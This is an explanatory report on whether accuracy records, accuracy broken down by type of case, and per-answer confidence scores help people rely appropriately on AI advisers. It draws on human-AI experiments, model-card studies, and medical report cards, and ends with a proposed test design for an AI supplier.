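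A good record does not guarantee honest advice in the next case. In Experiment 3, the model that had been right four times then argued for a false claim because it had been instructed to. In Experiment 1, people who had seen the model's errors thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it had been mistaken. A list of its right and wrong answers would not have shown them which explanation was correct, because honest mistakes and deliberate lies would both be listed as wrong answers.

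## Accuracy by type of case and confidence in each answer

Suppose the university's system predicts whether applicants will pass their first year, and its published record says it was right in 95 of the last 100 cases. The admissions officer is right in 90% of cases, so on these two figures she should adopt the system's answer whenever they disagree. But the 100 cases included 80 routine applications and 20 unusual ones, such as those from people who had left school decades earlier:

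| Applications | System right | Officer right, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 routine | 78 (97.5%) | 72 (90%) |
| 20 unusual | 17 (85%) | 18 (90%) |
| All 100 | 95 | 90 |

If she follows the system throughout, she gets 95 right. If she follows it only on the routine applications and uses her own judgment on the rest, she can expect to get 96 right, 78 routine and 18 unusual. She can't tell this from the average, because a system that was right on 76 of the routine applications and 19 of the unusual ones would also score 95, and she should follow that system on every application.

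The gain is only one case in 100, and it depends on her own accuracy with unusual applications. If she also finds them harder and gets 80% right, the system is still more accurate than she is. The 17 out of 20 is also uncertain, since a system that is 90% accurate would get 17 or fewer right out of 20 about a third of the time. It would take about 200 unusual cases for a gap of 5 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

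A publisher could show users how accurate the system has been on each type of case, or the system could attach a confidence score to each answer.

### Records broken down by type of case

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared the two methods directly. Their 272 US participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to predict whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000. After 10 practice cases, they made 40 predictions for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI system was right in 80% of cases.

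To find where the system tended to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict which of its answers were wrong. The tree used a branching series of simple questions to sort people into groups with similar characteristics. One set of participants saw the system's accuracy for "similar individuals" (82.5%, for example) beside every answer, along with its overall accuracy.

| What participants saw | Average share of correct predictions |
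| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The system's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after reading that the system is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer and a confidence score | 82.5% |

Anyone who copied all of the system's answers would have scored 80%, so only the last two groups did better than the system alone. They did not differ significantly from each other, and both did significantly better than people without AI, but the researchers recruited those people separately instead of assigning them at random. The fairer comparison for a published record is with the group that read only the overall figure. The group that saw the breakdown scored 1.9 points higher, which is less than one extra correct answer in 40. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

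The evidence is clearer that people used the figures to decide which answers to accept. When they saw either the breakdown by type of case or the confidence scores, the odds that they accepted a correct answer were about twice as high as when they saw the answer alone. Of the system's eight errors, four came with a figure below 80% and four with a figure above 80%. The breakdown cut the odds of accepting the errors with lower figures by about 45%, but raised the odds of accepting those with higher figures by nearly 90%. Confidence scores cut the odds by about 40% for the errors with lower figures and nearly tripled them for those with higher figures.

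Behzad and colleagues call the second kind of error overconfident. Yet even an accurate breakdown will lead people to accept some wrong answers, because a group of cases with 85% accuracy has 15 errors in every 100.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, classify satellite images or identify birds. Participants worked without AI, with an AI they believed was 90% accurate, or with the same AI and warnings about the types of case it often got wrong. Each saw 30 cases. The AI was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. The warnings appeared on the ten difficult cases and gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case.

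People with the warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. The warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with having the AI without them, but they helped with one pair of woodpeckers that the AI often confused. People without AI could tell the two birds apart, while people who had the AI without warnings tended to accept its mistakes. The warnings prevented most of this loss of accuracy.

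The warnings did not improve judgments of the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. But when there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because the reader can choose the opposite answer. Participants who reversed the AI's answer on all ten difficult reviews and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for copying every answer. The participants' actual average was below 22. Telling them to choose the other answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

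In both experiments the software matched each case with the right figure, but an officer who reads a published table has to decide which row an applicant belongs in. Training might help with this. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people, before they started work, plain-language rules about when to rely on an AI, and found that this could make the decisions people made with the AI more accurate.

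### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated score is not always useful. If the university's system gave all 100 applications a score of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer would learn only the average accuracy. Scores of 97.5% on routine applications and 85% on unusual ones would give her the same information as the table. A good score could also vary within each group, so that she could identify the doubtful cases.

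Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that people do act on such scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion from what they thought was an AI, and could then change their answer. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The suggestions were right for half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study solved about 26% on their own.

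In eight of the puzzles, the confidence label matched the outcome, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers. In seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had the moderate label.

The 20 points are therefore a gain over people's own first answers, and the advantage over the mismatched puzzles is 18 points. Neither number measures what a calibrated system would add, because even a calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong, and in the first set every confident answer was right. All the participants used the same system, and its high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were right or wrong in 8 cases out of 15, barely better than chance. The researchers then compared the cases where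 the labels matched with those where they didn't. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

The experiment shows how strongly the confidence label affected whether people followed the advice. The published odds imply that, among people who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice, a little over a third still ended with a wrong answer when the advice was labelled high-confidence, compared with about four in five when it was labelled low-confidence. Among people who began with the right answer and received wrong advice, about a third abandoned their answer when the label showed high confidence, compared with about one in eight when it showed low confidence.

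Confidence scores can also do harm when the adviser is less accurate than the person using it. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes an experiment in which 135 people identified objects in 192 blurred or distorted images, with help from one of three AI systems. One system was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Half the participants saw only the system's best guess. The others saw all 16 possible answers shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Everyone learned the right answer after each image.

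| AI system | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About equal | no significant effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

With those changes in odds, people who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time with the worst system and 73% with the best. People switched less often with the best system but did better, so the display seems to have helped them choose when to switch. They switched more often with the worst system and did worse.

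The least accurate system also had the least calibrated confidence scores, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of wrong answers. The display also showed people the system's second and third choices, which may have tempted them to switch.

### Whether people notice bad scores

Without help, few people notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch.

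The participants could hardly have done better, because they never saw the right answers. Even with the answers, ten cases would have been too few to judge the AI's accuracy, since an AI that is 80% accurate gets seven or fewer right out of ten about a third of the time. It was reasonable for them to accept the scores as given, but doing so made them less accurate on the 30 photographs that followed.

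In a second experiment, another 126 people read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Their decisions barely improved:

| AI's average confidence (true accuracy 70%) | Gain in accuracy after advice, no help | Gain with explanation and feedback |
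| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who learned that the AI was overconfident overcorrected. They adopted its advice 46% of the time, compared with 70% in the first experiment and 59% among people who knew they had a calibrated AI. They also trusted its predictions less, although its accuracy was the same. The explanation they read may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A reader who subtracted 20 points from an 80% confidence score would get 60%, below the 65% accuracy that people achieved alone. But this doesn't explain why the group with an underconfident AI also used it less than the calibrated group did, despite having reason to trust it more than its scores suggested.

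People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence scores if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, seeing only its confidence score, and were told the truth each time. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgments rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. The final results were as good as with ordinary scores, where the share rose from 62% to 86%.

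Learning the pattern was harder when high confidence meant that the answer was probably wrong. This group's accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members failed to learn the pattern by the researchers' standard. The confidence scores in all four groups separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, so someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of answers correctly. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent, as it is for the admissions officer.

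### When a breakdown helps more than a score

A breakdown by type of case is more useful when the system's errors cluster in a few types that the officer can recognise and judge better than the system does. She can learn two or three such types in advance, and an outsider can check the figures against past results. A confidence score is more useful when the errors are scattered among applications that look alike to her. But she also needs a table showing how often past answers in each range of scores, such as 80–90%, were right. She could then correct an overconfident score without having to learn how by trial and error. None of these experiments gave people such a table.

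Neither accuracy by type of case nor confidence in each answer helps if the officer struggles with the same cases as the system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites this as the reason confidence scores failed to improve decisions in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It also cites evidence that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate.

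Even a calibrated score can mislead someone who has information of her own. For example, answers with a score of 85% might be right 95% of the time when the officer feels unsure and only 60% when she feels sure. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a rational person who uses calibrated scores will always make worse decisions than she could, and that scores aligned with her own confidence would solve the problem. A published table cannot easily provide such scores, because the alignment depends on the reader.

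Too much detail can also make accuracy information less useful. Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree with 517 nodes but showed participants only a single figure from it, because they feared that the whole tree would be overwhelming. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short warnings that people can act on, and only for common or serious errors, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly.

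A long table is also less reliable. If the university split 1,000 past applicants into 50 types, each row would be based on about 20 cases. Even if the system were 95% accurate for every type, about four rows would show 17 or fewer right out of 20 by chance. An officer who is right 90% of the time would see 85% or less in those rows, override the system, and make more mistakes than if she had seen only the average.

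## Whether published records are consulted and used

Outside an experiment, the admissions officer has to find her system's record, read it and believe it before it can affect her forecasts. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from model documentation and medicine, where US agencies have published hospitals' and surgeons' results since the early 1990s. One recent experiment tested some of these steps with AI systems.

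### Ten AI systems of unknown quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, with a fresh choice of ten simulated AI systems for every decision. Participants judged whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of the systems, and after each decision they learned whether the answer was right. Each right answer earned £0.10.

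Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others could hold the mouse pointer over a system to see its accuracy in earlier tests. Every good system scored about 90% in those tests, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well in tests and badly in use because of flaws in their training data. The other bad systems scored about 65%. Participants knew how often a bad system had a high score.

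In the table, the second and third columns follow from the design, and the last converts the published earnings into accuracy.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random pick | Accuracy of a random pick among high scorers | Delegated decisions that went to bad systems, names only | The same, with scores | Gain in overall accuracy from seeing scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32% | 6% | 12 points |
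| 6 | 45% | 65% | 57% | 35% | 8 points |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92% | 85% | 3 points (not significant) |

People used the scores to decide which system to pick. Where six systems were bad, somebody choosing at random among the high scorers would get a bad one 33% of the time, and participants got one 35% of the time. Where nine were bad, the figures were 75% and 85%. Erlei and colleagues describe much larger shortfalls, of 15 and 55 percentage points, but they seem to have divided the bad high scorers by all ten systems instead of by the high scorers alone. (Where three were bad, participants did better than random choice among the high scorers should allow, which the design doesn't explain.)

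The scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, delegating therefore made sense for people who saw scores but not for those who saw only names, yet both groups delegated about equally often. With nine bad systems, delegating was a mistake for both groups, but they still delegated about a third of their decisions.

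Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They were right about 30 percentage points more often than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and were about 16 percentage points less accurate than if they had delegated everything. Participants in the speed-dating experiments also followed a better model too rarely after reading how accurate it was.

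The results also suggest that people looked at the scores. With six bad systems, about 98% of delegated decisions must have gone to a high scorer to produce the 35% in the table, compared with 60% if people had picked without looking. But participants could see a score with one movement of the mouse, and they had little other information. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting such information next to the decision instead of in separate documentation, where the officer would normally have to look for it.

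### Who reads model documentation

Developers often publish accuracy figures in a model card, a document that describes what an AI model is for and how it performed in tests. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found that they varied widely in how much information they contained. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Adding these cards was associated with a moderate increase in weekly downloads.

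More downloads could mean that people read the accuracy figures and liked them, but a good card also makes a model easier to run. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 cards for popular models and found that 17 contained sample code, while only 12 discussed intended uses, limitations or risks. The cards averaged about 1,100 words, so a user could easily copy the code without reading the rest. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read documentation from start to finish, while others read it only once they run into a problem. If the officer waits for a problem, she may already have used her system on a whole year's applicants.

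The content of accuracy records may also put readers off. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output, while the experts were more interested in supplying technical details and performance metrics. An average error of 22 points is the kind of information that suits the experts, but a clinician or an admissions officer would get more from a sentence on when to follow the system.

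US regulators required developers of certified health software to supply this information in model cards for the software's AI tools, until the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed the requirement in a rule published on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC's reasons included developers' reports of a lack of engagement by most clinical users.

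Developers pay to produce the cards, so they had an interest in reporting that few people used them. A card that doctors ignore can also still be useful to the hospital that buys the software. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals that still want the information may now have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts and market pressure will take over much of what certification used to guarantee.

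### Report cards for surgeons and hospitals

Researchers have studied medical report cards for much longer, and have examined real choices. *Referring physicians' intention to use hospital report cards for hospital referral purposes* describes two ways in which a public record could improve care. Patients and the doctors who refer them could choose better hospitals and surgeons, or the hospitals and surgeons could improve because their results are public.

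The evidence for the first is weak. Pennsylvania publishes a report on heart bypass surgery every year or two. For each surgeon with at least 30 operations, it shows whether fewer patients died than expected, about as many, or more, given how ill they were. In *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2021) studied 10,742 bypass patients who had surgery within 50 miles of home between 2008 and 2017. They compared the effect of a good report card with that of an average of four or more stars on Vitals, a website where patients review doctors.

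A high online rating raised the odds that a patient would choose a surgeon by about 37% compared with a low one. A good report card, which meant that a surgeon's patients were unusually likely to survive, changed the odds by −6%, with a margin of error from −21% to +13%, so it may have had no effect. Dividing these estimates by the effect of distance converts them to miles. Patients would travel about 1.1 miles further for a surgeon with a high online rating, but less than half a mile further for one with a good report card, even at the top of the margin of error.

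The study could not show whether patients avoided surgeons with higher-than-expected death rates, because it grouped these surgeons with those whose rates were ordinary. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes some evidence that patients do avoid them. In New York, Mukamel and colleagues (2004) found that a higher death rate lowered a surgeon's odds of being selected by about 7–8%.

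Epstein (2010) found no change in where Pennsylvania's doctors referred patients in response to such reports. Referrals to surgeons with low death rates changed by 0.0 percentage points and referrals to those with high death rates by −0.3, and the standard errors were small enough to make a shift of more than about 2 points unlikely. Doctors ought to be better than patients at reading these reports, so difficulty with statistics is unlikely to be the whole reason that patients don't respond.

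People may also care about something other than the outcome the publisher measured. In a Michigan experiment listed in the same review, Martino and colleagues (2012) randomly encouraged some people to use a report on family doctors. Those people chose doctors with higher patient-satisfaction scores, but not better overall clinical quality. This fits the Pennsylvania results, where patients responded to other patients' reviews and ignored the death rates.

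Many people don't know that the records exist. In a Korean survey of 494 people, *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction on the choice* found that 61% knew little or nothing about the government's public hospital ratings. Before the researchers explained the ratings, only 9.9% said they would choose a hospital for a heart attack because of its good rating, while 62.8% said they would go to one nearby. Some of these people may have been right to ignore the ratings, because a heart attack needs fast treatment.

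People seem to use quality information more when they have time to choose. *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share* found that US hospitals with better scores had larger market shares for hip and knee replacements and, to a lesser extent, for heart attacks, but not for bypass surgery. The associations were modest, and good hospitals may attract patients for reasons unrelated to their published scores.

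A surgeon's record can also be too short to deserve much attention. Suppose that 2% of bypass patients die under an ordinary surgeon and 4% under a bad one. After 30 operations, the ordinary surgeon has a 55% chance of having had no deaths, and the bad one has a 29% chance. A patient who sees no deaths in 30 operations therefore learns little about which kind of surgeon she has.

### Records that work without readers

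A published record can lead an adviser to improve even if the adviser's users never read it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, in which researchers ranked 24 hospitals and spread the results through newspapers, libraries and a website. A second set of hospitals received a report privately, and a third received none. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in the other two. Public exposure probably explains the difference, because the private group also knew its own results.

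The same exposure can make people avoid difficult cases. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta. Only the bypass patient's death would count in the public figures. An AI supplier could similarly improve its published accuracy by having the system decline to assess unusual applicants. The publisher should therefore report how many cases the system declined along with how many it got right.

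### What carries over to AI advisers

A bypass patient chooses a surgeon once, often in a hurry, from the few within reach. The admissions officer uses the same system hundreds of times, so ten minutes reading its record could improve many decisions. The record can also be much longer than a surgeon's, because a supplier can test a system on thousands of past cases, though an update may make those results out of date.

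However, the admissions officer usually can't choose her system. The university's buyers can, and they may be the record's most important readers. Mukamel and colleagues (2002) found that New York surgeons with higher risk-adjusted death rates were less likely to get contracts. If buyers of AI systems behave similarly, a record could keep the university from buying a bad system, even if it doesn't change how the officer uses a good one.

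Lack of awareness and the effort of looking it up are likely to be obstacles to using an AI record too, but software can reduce both by showing the record beside each forecast. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which displaying hygiene grades more prominently led customers to choose restaurants with better grades. Getting readers to believe the record is harder. Suppliers have reasons to publish favourable results and leave out the rest. Readers therefore have good reason to discount a record that a supplier compiled itself, unlike Pennsylvania's report cards, which the surgeons do not write.

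### A test that a publisher could run

A supplier with many university customers could find out what its record does by randomly assigning admissions officers to four groups:

| Group | What the system's information page shows |
| --- | --- |
| No record | How to use the system, with no accuracy information |
| Summary | The system's average error |
| Summary and comparison | The same figure beside the average error of admissions officers on the same cases |
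| Cases | A random sample of past forecasts with the actual results, misses included |

If officers in the same office are likely to discuss the page, the supplier should assign whole offices instead of individuals.

Each officer would then work through 40 files of former students, recording a first estimate, seeing the system's forecast and then recording a final estimate. The supplier already has results for past students but not for applicants the universities rejected, so the test would cover only the kind of applicant who is admitted. The 40 files must not appear in the published record.

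The supplier should log who opens the page, but compare the groups as it assigned them, including everyone who never looked, because officers who open such pages may be more careful forecasters anyway. Suppose that one officer in five opens the page and the group's average error falls by 0.5 percentage points. If the record affected only the people who read it, it reduced their error by an average of 2.5 points. Detecting the 0.5-point effect takes about 25 times as many officers as detecting a 2.5-point effect would if everyone read the page, so the supplier will probably need a large sample. It could also show the record on the forecasting screen to half of each group that has one. If error falls only for that half, the record is useful but should be moved to the forecasting screen.

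Regardless of how much trust the officers report, the main result is how far the final forecasts are, on average, from what the students achieved, measured over enough files to approximate expected error.

A lower error shows that a record helped, but not whether officers still rely on the system too little or too much. The supplier can find this out from the errors that remain. Take the earlier case of the officer who moved from the 70th percentile to the 61st after a forecast of 40, a weight of 30%. If students with files like that one finish at the 52nd percentile on average, she should have moved further. The size of the shortfall is

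remaining weight = (actual result − final forecast) ÷ (system's forecast − first estimate)

which here is (52 − 61) ÷ (40 − 70) = 0.3. She should have given the system a weight of 60%. Single students' results are too erratic for this, so the supplier would estimate the remaining weight across all files, as the slope of a line through the origin with the top of the fraction on the vertical axis and the bottom on the horizontal one.

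| Remaining weight | Average error of final forecasts | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly above zero | Higher than necessary | Too little |
| Clearly below zero | Higher than necessary | Too much |
| About zero | Well above the best achievable | Right on average, but on the wrong files |
| About zero | Close to the best achievable | Appropriate |

The supplier could estimate the best achievable error by using a separate set of files to find the rule that best combines the officer's first estimate, the system's forecast and the type of applicant. The rule should use only information an officer could have known. In the group without a record, a positive remaining weight may not reflect a mistake by anyone, because the officers could not have known how good the system was. It would show how much accuracy a record could add. In the group that saw the human comparison, the same result would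 be much better evidence of under-reliance.

The supplier should run the whole test twice, once with a system that is more accurate than the officers and once with one that is less accurate. This won't harm the students, because their real results are already in. A useful record would lead officers to give more weight to the more accurate system and less to the other. If they give more weight to both, they have become more willing to follow a system without getting better at judging it, and their forecasts with the less accurate system will get worse.
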